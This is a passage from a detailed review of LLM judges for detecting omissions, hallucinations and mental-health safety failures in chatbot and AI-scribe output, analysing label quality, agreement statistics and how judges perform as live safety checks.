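A different weakness of the pipeline is that it extracts facts in much the same way as the researchers did when they built the benchmark, and with the same model, so it may be especially good at finding the facts they chose to delete. The researchers respond that a crude fact-checking method, which used different prompts and another model to extract the facts, scored 0.80 on the same pairs. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed. The physician, who was a co-author but didn't know which method had given which verdict, sided with the pipeline every time.

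Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, applied a similar idea to AI summaries of hospital stays. They trained a small model on thousands of doctors' summaries to predict which sentences from the records a doctor would include, instead of asking an LLM which facts matter. An LLM then checks whether the AI summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences.

Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 patients. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of them, compared with 33% when GPT-5-mini ranked the sentences. This suggests that deciding what matters is much of the difficulty. The clinicians often disagreed, and both confirmed only 28%. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions the method missed.

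### Notes from commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues also tried the judges on notes with natural errors. The notes came from a companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), in which three commercial AI scribes wrote 565 notes of 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each important possible error it found. An omission remained after this review in 87 notes (15%).

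The judges assessed those 87 notes and 174 others in which the review had confirmed no error of any kind.

| Method | Benchmark: omissions / clean notes flagged | Scribe notes, same threshold | Scribe notes, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain judge | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% | not tested |
| Pipeline | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% | not tested |
| GEPA prompt with reasoning | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% | 32.2% / 5.2% |

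Every method flagged more of the scribe notes than of the benchmark notes, both among clean notes and among those with omissions. A model had repaired the benchmark's clean notes until they contained nearly all the listed facts, and real notes are rarely that complete. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per scribe note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. The GEPA prompt's rule failed on the scribe notes because only 56% of the supposedly clean ones scored 10.

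The false-alarm rates on scribe notes are upper limits, because the review was strict and some of the candidates counted as false alarms may be real errors. A physician looked at nine important candidates that the review had rejected, and all nine seemed to be genuine errors. When Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction, the share of candidates confirmed rose from 9% to 79%.

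With a new, lower threshold, the GEPA prompt caught 28 of the 87 notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 9 of the 174 notes without them. The plain judge, at its original threshold, caught 26 and wrongly flagged 17. The GEPA prompt is better, but only slightly, and its advantage would be even smaller if the researchers chose the new threshold using these same notes. They did not recalibrate the pipeline, so its false-alarm rate on real notes remains above 20%.

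The plain judge did much better here than on the benchmark, where it could hardly tell the two kinds of note apart. One possible reason is that a scribe note with an omission can also contain other errors, and a judge that flags it for an invented detail still counts as correct. AI models had also originally found all of these omissions, so the test leaves out any that AI models tend to miss. The pipeline's flags are easier to interpret because they name a fact. It flagged 45 notes with omissions, and in 34 of them the flag appeared, based on matching words, to name the omission that the review had confirmed.

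At the scribes' omission rate, about 154 of 1,000 notes would have an omission. With its original threshold, the GEPA prompt would catch 131 of those 154 and raise about 374 false alarms. With the new threshold, it would catch 50 and raise 44 false alarms. To choose such a threshold, an operator needs a set of its own notes that someone has already checked for omissions.

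## When the human labels are disputed

Human labels used as the answer key raise the same doubts as the labels on the scribe notes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges check news summaries, then re-examined cases where a judge disagreed with the original label. When both judges disagreed with the label, the people who settled the disputes sided with the judges in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other.

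The original labels very probably contain errors, but it is unclear how many. The adjudicators read the judges' reasons before deciding, and they never checked a label that both judges agreed with.

### Two labelling rules

The judges were GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each judge read an article and its summary, gave a reason, and then quoted the first part of the summary that the article didn't support, or wrote "none". Any quotation counted as a flag.

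SummEval has 1,600 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and QAGS-C has 235. The yes-or-no labels come from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), which converted 11 datasets to a common format. Three experts had rated each SummEval summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article, and a summary counts as hallucinated if any of them gave it less than 5. In QAGS-C, three people judged each sentence by majority vote, and a summary counts as hallucinated if even one sentence was judged inconsistent. By these labels, 18.4% of the summaries in SummEval and 51.9% of those in QAGS-C are hallucinated.

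The rule for combining annotators' judgments can greatly affect the labels. Suppose three annotators each independently object to 5% of sound summaries and 60% of faulty ones. If one objection is enough, 14% of the sound summaries and 94% of the faulty ones are labeled "hallucinated". Under a majority vote, the shares are 0.7% and 65%. The same judge would appear to miss more hallucinations under the first rule and to raise more false alarms under the second.

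The experts in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) differed in their individual ratings. Their agreement across all the qualities they rated was only 0.41 in the first round, although it rose to 0.71 in the second.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) recruited the QAGS-C annotators for *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, although Atasoy and colleagues describe the annotators as experts. The annotators were also told to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so a judge that passes an ungrammatical but accurate sentence could appear to miss a hallucination.

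Even the same stated rule can produce different labels. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes the same rule for SummEval but reports that only 9.4% of summaries are inconsistent. Its version has 1,700 summaries, but even if the extra 100 were all consistent, the rate would fall only from 18.4% to 17.3%. A judge with 75% recall and an 11% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.67 if 18.4% of summaries were inconsistent, and 0.53 if 9.4% were.

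### What the adjudicators decided

At least one LLM judge disagreed with the human label on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two of the study's authors reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. Working separately, they agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, and then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

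| Who disagreed with the label | Their verdict | Upheld, QAGS-C | Upheld, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | hallucination | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Both judges | clean | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Gemini only | hallucination | 6 of 6 | 20 of 25 |
| Gemini only | clean | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT only | hallucination | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT only | clean | 0 of 11 | 1 of 8 |

The adjudicators were much more willing to add a hallucination label than to remove one. They agreed with the judge in 72 of the 78 cases where it had flagged a summary not labelled as hallucinated, but in only 28 of the 63 cases where it had passed a summary labelled as hallucinated. This helped Gemini more than GPT, because most of the cases where Gemini alone disagreed with the human label were flags, while most of GPT's were passes.

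In SummEval, all three experts had given full marks to each of the 34 summaries that both judges flagged. The adjudicators called all of them hallucinations. The experts may have overlooked errors in all 34, but the adjudicators may also have used a stricter standard, since they relied on their own definitions of hallucination.

### Scores before and after the review

The next table shows each judge's scores against the original and revised labels. The accuracies are the published figures. Recall and false-positive rates are calculated from the counts above, assuming for SummEval that the 142 unreviewed disputes would have turned out like the first 100.

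| Dataset | Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% → 90.2% | 82% → 83% | 10% → 1% |
| QAGS-C | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% → 96.2% | 89% → 94% | 14% → 1% |
| SummEval | GPT-5 Mini | 88.7% → 91.0% | 70% → 78% | 7% → 0% |
| SummEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% → 90.7% | 75% → 92% | 11% → 1% |

GPT's accuracy rose by 4.25 points on QAGS-C and 2.34 on SummEval, while Gemini's rose by 8.51 points on QAGS-C and 3.80 on SummEval. GPT's gain on QAGS-C came entirely from a drop in false alarms from 11 to 1, and it still missed 22 hallucinations.

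The revised accuracies that Atasoy and colleagues report for SummEval can't be right. They estimate that both judges matched the revised label on 92.4% of summaries, so each judge's accuracy must be at least 92.4%. They say they extrapolated from the 100 reviewed cases to the other 142, but doing so raises accuracy by about 5.7 points for GPT and 10.9 for Gemini, far more than they report.

The labels also affect the comparison between datasets. Gemini's recall was about 15 points lower on SummEval than on QAGS-C against the original labels, but only about 2 points lower against the revised ones. GPT's gap shrank from 12 points to 6. If the revised labels are correct, much of the original recall gap between these datasets came from the labels.

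### Whether the revised labels are better

The adjudicators saw the original label and both judges' reasons, which could have drawn their attention to real errors or persuaded them to accept weak objections. Cecil and Freedman recorded medical experts' opinions before and after they read comments from annotators and a judge. The experts initially found no error in 22% of cases. After reading the comments, they changed their minds in more than a third of those, mostly to report a minor error. It is unclear how many of these changes were correct.

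The procedure for settling ties also favoured the judges. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the decision went to a majority vote that counted their votes, the original label and the two judges' verdicts. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so the judges won whenever they both opposed the original label. At most 5 QAGS-C cases and 17 SummEval cases could have reached this vote, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

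A blind review gives better evidence that some labels are wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined the verdicts of four older models on four other datasets from the *TRUE* collection. Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases where the models disagreed with the original labels, without seeing either the labels or the verdicts. They sided with the models in 28% to 62% of these cases, depending on the dataset. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators overturned the label in 54% of the QAGS-C disputes and 78% of the SummEval ones. Those rates could be higher because the adjudicators saw the judges' reasons, but the judges were also newer and the datasets were different.

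In the blind review, the corrected labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. They lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the original labels, from 76% to 73%. DeBERTa's AUC rank among nine models fell from second to eighth. It may have done worse because it had learned some of the original annotators' mistakes.

Neither study reviewed cases in which the models and the original label agreed, so any mistake that both made went uncorrected. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in 500 summaries that annotators had labelled consistent. They told an LLM to suggest as many possible errors as it could, reviewed the suggestions themselves, and found errors in 128 of the summaries.

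They also tested four LLMs, which most often missed details that were true but absent from the article. When annotators replaced these details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of them. A human annotator who knows that a detail is true could make the same mistake as the model, and a review of disagreements would never find it.

Cecil and Freedman also measured how much a judge benefits when its own flags help select the cases for review. They ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt and scored the new verdicts against the finished labels. Median precision fell from 90% to about 82%, and recall fell by 4 to 6 points. Some of the new false alarms may be real errors that nobody had reviewed.

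Reviewing a random sample avoids this problem. Honovich and colleagues found wrong labels in 35 of 80 cases where their three best detectors all disagreed with the label, but in only 10 of 100 cases chosen at random. The error rate among disputed labels is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in the whole dataset.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

Some disputes arise because the judge's prompt and the annotators define hallucination differently. For example, only one of the definitions may count a correct detail as a hallucination when the reference answer doesn't mention it.

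Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how much this matters with 900 answers to short questions. A human annotator labelled an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim. Seven judges then assessed the answers twice, first with a prompt that counted anything unsupported as a hallucination and then with one that matched the annotator's rule. These rates are calculated from the published error counts for four of the judges, with the unsupported-claims prompt first:

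| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% → 88% | 76% → 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% → 84% | 51% → 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% → 86% | 17% → 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% → 35% | 43% → 5% |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged three-quarters of the correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged about one in six. A strong model can therefore look like a poor judge because of how it applies one definition. In a test with GPT-5-mini, making the first prompt as detailed as the second without changing its definition had no detectable effect, which showed that the definition caused the improvement. Llama-3-8B missed most of the hallucinations with the second prompt, so matching the definitions isn't enough for a weak judge.

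The extra flags are false alarms only under this annotator's rule. Many of them would be correct for summaries and for chatbots that answer from documents, where unsupported claims count as errors. A researcher who uses one prompt on datasets with different definitions of hallucination could mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in the judge's ability.

### Label errors when hallucinations are rare

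Wrong labels can make recall depend on prevalence, even though it doesn't when the labels are right. Suppose annotators find every real hallucination but also wrongly label 1% of the clean replies as hallucinated. A perfect judge passes those clean replies, and each one counts as a miss.

| | 2% hallucinations | 24% hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucinations | 20 | 240 |
| Clean replies labelled as hallucinated | 9.8 | 7.6 |
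| Measured recall of a perfect judge | 67% | 97% |
| Measured recall of a judge with 70% recall and 20% false positives | 54% | 68% |

If a share p of replies contain hallucinations and annotators wrongly label a share e of the clean replies as hallucinated, a perfect judge's measured recall is p / [p + e(1 − p)]. When hallucinations are rare, mislabelling even a small share of the clean replies can add many false labels to the few correct ones.

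If annotators instead overlook a quarter of the hallucinations and make no other errors, a perfect judge's measured recall is still 100%, but its measured precision falls to 75%, however common hallucinations are in the dataset.

An error rate of 1% is modest for a task in which annotators often disagree. In the real chat logs, they disagreed on roughly 18% of replies. In QAGS-C, adjudicators finally considered 103 summaries clean, after removing a hallucination label from 6 of them (5.8%). If annotators mislabeled clean replies at that rate, a perfect judge's measured recall would be only about 26% on data with 2% hallucinations.

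Wrong labels of this kind are unlikely to explain the results in the mental health study. GPT-4o-mini missed 79 of the 87 labelled hallucinations in the custom dataset, so about nine in ten of the 87 labels would have to be wrong for it to be a good judge. Its recall was also higher there than on the Kaggle data, although hallucinations were much rarer in the full custom dataset. If both datasets had the same rate of false labels, its recall should have been lower on the custom dataset.

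## Judges with clinical rubrics in mental health

GPT-4o-mini, given a generic prompt without clinical criteria, missed at least nine in ten hallucinations in the mental health study. Other researchers who gave judges criteria written with clinicians report much better results. In the most thorough of these studies, the judges agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

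These studies mostly measure agreement over all ratings rather than the share of rare errors a judge catches. In the study with the best results, the chatbots also failed often, usually in ways that are easy to check, such as never asking whether the user was suicidal.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley and colleagues, 2026) evaluates VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studies replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MentalAlign-70k, in which each judge gave 70,000 ratings of qualities such as empathy and safety.

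| | VERA-MH | Psychosis study | MentalAlign-70k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 90 simulated conversations | 64 replies to 16 messages | 10,000 replies to 1,000 messages |
| Criteria | 30 items in 5 dimensions, 4 possible ratings | 7 yes/no questions | 7 qualities, scored 1 to 5 |
| Human raters | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | 2 people without clinical training | 3 experts with psychiatric training |
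| Agreement between raters | α = 0.77 | κ = 0.80 | not reported |
| Judges | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen, Kimi | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Agreement between judge and raters | α = 0.77 to 0.82 | κ = 0.56 to 0.75 | ICC = 0.26 to 0.95 |

### What the agreement statistics mean

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. Some of it happens by chance, especially if both raters use one rating most of the time. Researchers therefore often report

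(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) applies this to two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha (α) extends it to larger groups.

In the VERA-MH study, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. Given how often they used each of the four ratings, they would agree about 28% of the time by chance. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore (0.83 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.77.

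Correcting for chance can greatly lower an agreement score. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an LLM and human annotators agreed on 78% to 87% of counselling dialogues, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39. Those figures imply that they would have agreed on 64% to 80% of the dialogues by chance, probably because most of the dialogues were harmful.

Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the real differences between items with the disagreement between raters. If nearly every item deserves a 4 or a 5, the items differ little, and the ICC can be low even though the raters' scores are always close. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three judges score 3,000 chatbot messages using the same rubric. For consistency of tone, α was 0.81 but the ICC was 0.28, because the judges gave almost everything a 4 or a 5.

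### VERA-MH: conversations about suicide risk

The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH and employed all six clinicians who rated the conversations. Everyone who wrote the validation study reported working for the company and holding equity in it. The conversations, ratings and code are public, so outsiders can check the results.

The researchers wrote ten user profiles that differed in suicide risk and in how openly the user would talk about it. Language models played these users in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists rated the conversations. They trained on the rubric beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations.

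Raters use the rubric to assess whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. They give each of these five dimensions one of four ratings: best practice, not ideal but unlikely to cause harm, "high potential for harm", or not relevant. They base each rating on concrete items, such as whether the chatbot gave a valid 24-hour crisis resource, and the most serious failure determines the rating. The LLM judges received the same items and instructions as the raters.

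All four judges had an α between 0.77 and 0.82 with the clinicians' majority rating. Comparing this with the α of 0.77 between individual clinicians makes the judges look slightly better than they are, because a majority rating is less noisy than one person's. When Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, α was 0.76, so GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

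The rating rules also raise the agreement score. If a conversation contains no sign of risk, the last four dimensions are automatically rated "not relevant", so one shared decision counts as five matching ratings. In checks that accounted for this or for the severity of disagreements, α between GPT-4o and the clinicians was 0.71 to 0.79.

Agreement between the judges and the clinicians also varied by chatbot. GPT-4o's α with the clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. The other judges showed a similar pattern, though a bias towards its own replies could explain some of GPT-4o's gap. The clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's replies, and in practice sessions they had been less consistent on chatbots that wrote longer, more complicated replies.

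### Which failures the VERA-MH judges caught

Of the clinicians' 450 majority ratings, 106 were "high potential for harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same rating in 82 of these cases (77%) and GPT-5.2 in 90 (85%), with the other two judges, including GPT-4o, in between. Sonnet had the highest α of the four judges but the lowest recall. GPT-4o gave the harmful rating 98 times in total, so between 8 and 16 of those were false positives, a rate of about 2% to 5%.

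This is far better than any result in the mental health study, but the errors were different, because VERA-MH hardly tests hallucinations. Individual clinicians gave 322 "harmful" ratings, and 282 of them (88%) were for omissions, where the chatbot failed to do something. In 144 cases, it hadn't checked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. GPT-4o-mini's recall on omissions in the mental health study's custom dataset was not much lower than the VERA-MH judges' recall, but it also flagged most of the replies that had no omissions.

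GPT-4o did worse on a less common kind of failure, and its overall α of 0.81 does not reflect this. In the dimension on the limits of an AI, clinicians gave a harmful rating 37 times out of 270, in 27 cases because the chatbot had diagnosed the user. With three clinicians rating each conversation, that is equivalent to about 12 of the 90 conversations. GPT-4o flagged only three, one of them for a diagnosis.

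Some failures were too rare to test. Clinicians gave only two ratings of "harmful" for unsupportive conversation, one of them for validating the user too much, so the study can't show whether a judge would detect a chatbot warmly agreeing with a user's suicidal thinking.

### Psychosis: one judge or a jury

Reese and colleagues turned published case descriptions into 16 first-person messages and collected replies from four chatbots. In one message, the user claimed to be able to make any wish come true and to be under attack from people who looked like green shadows. Llama suggested creating a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", depending on the user's powers.

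Three psychologists and two psychiatrists helped write seven yes/no questions, such as whether a reply validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people without clinical training used these questions to rate the replies, with a κ of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The study therefore measures how well LLM judges agree with laypeople who apply clinicians' criteria, not with clinicians themselves.

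Each judge answered one question about one reply at a time, for 448 answers in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a κ of 0.75 with the human consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three had a κ of 0.74. With only 64 replies, the difference between Gemini and the majority vote is too small to matter, but voting clearly didn't help, probably because Qwen and Kimi were weaker than Gemini.

The jury's κ varied much more between questions, from 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to a professional to 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. A judge can look for a referral in the text, while deciding whether a reply builds on a delusion takes interpretation. (κ also depends on how common each failure is, which may account for part of the gap.)

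Even perfect agreement would not show that the criteria are right. Any challenge to a delusion counts as a failure under the rubric, yet Reese and colleagues also cite guidelines under which clinicians should encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. A judge that follows the rubric exactly could flag a reply that some clinicians would approve of.

### MentalAlign-70k: which qualities judges rate reliably

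The messages in MentalAlign-70k come from real counselling sources, though AI rephrased some of them. Each of the 1,000 messages has ten replies, one from the source data and nine from language models. The experts and judges scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, using a short description of each score. On safety, for example, a 5 means "fully safe" and a 1 means "unsafe or ethically concerning".

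The ICCs in this table show whether a judge's scores differed between the nine models in the same way as the experts' scores. The last column shows how much higher the judge's scores were than the experts' on average. The ranges cover the four judges.

| Quality | Experts' average score | ICC | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.7 | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 4.0 | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
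| Empathy | 4.0 | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 3.9 | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 4.5 | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 4.5 | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 4.7 | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges are reliable on guidance and informativeness, less certain on empathy, and unreliable on safety and relevance. On empathy, the judges gave much higher scores than the experts but ranked the models in a similar order.

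The low ICCs for safety are partly a ceiling effect. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, while their guidance scores ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. With so little difference between models, small disagreements are enough to lower the ICC, but the low ICCs still give no reason to trust the judges on safety.

The high ICCs are also less useful for checking individual replies than they look. They compare each model's average over about 1,000 replies, and averaging removes most of the noise in single ratings. The correlation for single replies follows from the published mean squared error (MSE), the judge's average bias b, and the standard deviations of the experts' and judge's scores, s₁ and s₂:

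r = (s₁² + s₂² + b² − MSE) / (2 s₁ s₂).

This gives correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 for guidance and 0.36 to 0.52 for safety. A judge that ranks nine chatbots accurately on guidance can therefore be quite wrong about a particular reply. Badawi and colleagues don't report how many replies the experts considered unsafe or how many of those the judges caught.

In *TherapyGym* (2026), a judge with a detailed rubric for 11 therapy skills had an average correlation of 0.56 with human raters. The paper compares this with a reliability of 0.59 between human raters in a 1986 study, but the two figures are different statistics, calculated from different conversations.

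### Why high agreement and low recall don't conflict

Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 3.5% of safe ones, roughly as GPT-4o did in VERA-MH. Its agreement with perfect labels depends on what share of the replies are unsafe.

| | 24% unsafe | 2% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 88% | 32% |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 96% |
| κ | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Raw agreement here is the same as accuracy, so it can be high even for a poor judge when errors are rare. κ is less misleading, since a judge that never flagged anything would get 0, but κ falls sharply in this example even though the judge hasn't changed. A κ or α from a test with many unsafe replies therefore doesn't carry over to a service where they are rare.

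In the mental health study, GPT-4o-mini agreed with 76% of the hallucination labels on the Kaggle data, but its κ was about 0.02. Calculating κ for one type of error can therefore reveal a judge that misses nearly all errors of that type. When researchers pool many ratings, good results on common failures can hide poor results on rare ones, as happened with the diagnoses in VERA-MH.

High agreement between judges can also hide missed failures. The three judges in Keeman and Keeman's study had an α of 0.77 when rating how well chatbots handled a crisis, as high as the clinicians in VERA-MH. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8% of the crisis turns as failures and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 9.7%, so Gemini flagged fewer than a third of the turns Claude flagged. A psychologist who rated a sample gave much lower scores than Gemini. This suggests that Gemini was too lenient, but the evidence comes from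 one person, who had helped design the rubric.

Judges can also agree with one another and all be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with two independent clinicians on 50 replies and concluded that the judges' safety rates were too high.

### What best explains the better results

The higher share of unsafe replies can't explain the VERA-MH results by itself. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on harmful ratings, which doesn't depend on that share, was between 0.86 and 0.91 when calculated from its recall and false-positive rate. No judge in the main results of the mental health study got above 0.66. But failures may also be easier to spot in a test that has many of them.

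Stronger judge models probably don't explain the difference either. GPT-4o, from 2024, did about as well as GPT-5.2 in VERA-MH, while GPT-5 did poorly in the mental health study.

Using simulated users may have raised GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians. Agreement was closer when the user's risk was imminent or the user spoke openly about it, although these groups were small. Real people often only hint at suicidal thoughts. The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average, and often judged users to be more or less open than intended. However, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as closely on less realistic conversations as on more realistic ones, and nobody compared simulated conversations with real ones.

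The rubric is the most plausible explanation, mainly because it replaces a general verdict with questions about visible behaviour. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version in which the judge answers up to 35 mostly yes/no questions, one at a time. They write that this made ratings more consistent among clinicians and between clinicians and judges, but give no before-and-after figures. Tests outside mental health also support this explanation. In Burdisso and colleagues' experiment, Qwen raised very few false alarms when the researchers asked it about one specific deviation.

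But clinicians can disagree even when they share a rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors with a calibrated rubric. Agreement was low, with ICCs of 0.09 to 0.30, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings with different clinical philosophies, one prioritizing safety and another keeping the user engaged. Because they disagreed this much, no LLM judge could agree closely with all three.

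The VERA-MH clinicians may have agreed more because their items were more concrete, they trained together, or they worked for the same company. Psychiatrists with different philosophies could probably still agree on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number, but they might disagree about how direct the chatbot should have been.

DeLucia and colleagues' detailed rubrics also did little to help judges find incomplete medical replies. For one rubric, judges had to assess potential harm to the patient, which is much harder to determine than whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicide.

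No one appears to have tested the generic 1-to-10 prompt on the VERA-MH conversations, or VERA-MH's items on the replies from the mental health study. The first test would take little work, because the conversations and clinicians' ratings are already public. If the generic prompt did nearly as well as VERA-MH's items, the judge's performance would be mostly due to the conversations and the kinds of failure they contain. The second test would need new labels, because annotators marked those replies for hallucinations and omissions. Also, few of VERA-MH's items apply to a user who isn't at risk of suicide.

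## Using a judge as a safety check

An operator can use a judge to block replies before users see them, to flag replies for human review, or to estimate how often the chatbot makes mistakes. Different scores matter for each use.

When a judge blocks replies, recall is the share of bad replies it stops, and the false-positive rate is the share of good replies it blocks by mistake. When it flags replies for human review, recall still matters, but so does the number of flags, because staff can read only so many. Precision shows how much of their review time goes to false alarms. When the judge is used to estimate the chatbot's error rate, individual verdicts can be wrong as long as the operator knows the judge's recall and specificity accurately.

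Neither main detector in the mental health study looks good enough to block replies, because GPT-4o-mini misses more than 90% of hallucinations and the trained classifier flags about a fifth of replies that contain no hallucinations.

### 100,000 replies

Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies and 1.97% of them contain a hallucination, the rate in the custom dataset of Hussain and colleagues. Then 1,970 replies contain hallucinations and 98,030 do not.

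| | GPT-4o-mini, recall 9.3% | GPT-4o-mini, recall 1.6% | Trained classifier, recall 67.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught | 183 | 32 | 1,326 |
| Hallucinations missed | 1,787 | 1,938 | 644 |
| Clean replies flagged | 0 to about 4,000 | about 130 | about 20,000 |

Only about 6% of the classifier's flags would be right. Reviewers would read 16 flagged replies for each hallucination they found, and at a minute per reply, reading all the flagged replies would take about 356 hours. The replies the classifier passed would be safer than average, but 0.8% would still contain a hallucination.

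All these figures hold only if the detectors' recall and false-positive rates are the same in the live service. That is doubtful, because GPT-4o-mini's recall differed almost sixfold between two datasets. The false-positive rates in the first and last columns are also uncertain, because each comes from only about 87 clean replies.

### Blocking replies

A judge that blocks too many replies can withhold help a user needs. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, had Llama-3.3-70B judge replies from 294 mental health conversations against four safety rules, whose content two clinical psychology trainees had decided. One rule requires a crisis resource, such as the US crisis line 988, if the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm.

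For 94 of the conversations, the clinicians had labelled whether the user's message called for such a resource. The judge caught 11 of the 13 violations but also flagged 23 of the 81 conversations without a violation (28%). Across the whole sample, 65 replies contained 988 or 911, and the judge wrongly flagged 55 of them for lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the reply contained one, it detected one in 54 of those 55. An operator could avoid this mistake with a text search for the two numbers.

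Lyu and colleagues built an alternative in which the model answers factual questions about the conversation, a text search looks for the crisis numbers, and fixed rules decide what to do. If a fact is uncertain, the system defaults to the more dangerous answer. It never required a crisis number that was already there, but it raised more false alarms than the judge on the labelled conversations (39 out of 81).

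They also tested the system on 500 borderline health prompts from a benchmark of excessive refusals. It blocked 80 replies, added a referral to 364 and left 56 unchanged. Sending every uncertain case to a person instead would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. Ordinary messages should cause fewer problems than these prompts, but an operator still can't assume that people could review every uncertain case. The researchers say the system isn't ready for users.

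### Sending conversations to people

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes human review in Ash, a live mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI. The paper's judge checks conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, not for hallucinations, so we can't infer from its scores how well a hallucination judge would do.

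The researchers ran the judge four times on each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. Psychologists reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged at least once but in which Ash's own safety classifier had not detected a risk. They confirmed a risk in 45 of these 276 conversations (16%). The psychologists couldn't keep up with this many reviews, so for 10,000 conversations from December the researchers required flags in at least three of the four runs. The psychologists then reviewed 68 conversations and confirmed a risk in 35 (51%).

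The stricter rule would still have caught every failure found in September. In three conversations about self-harm, the user had received no crisis resources, and the judge had flagged each one at least three times.

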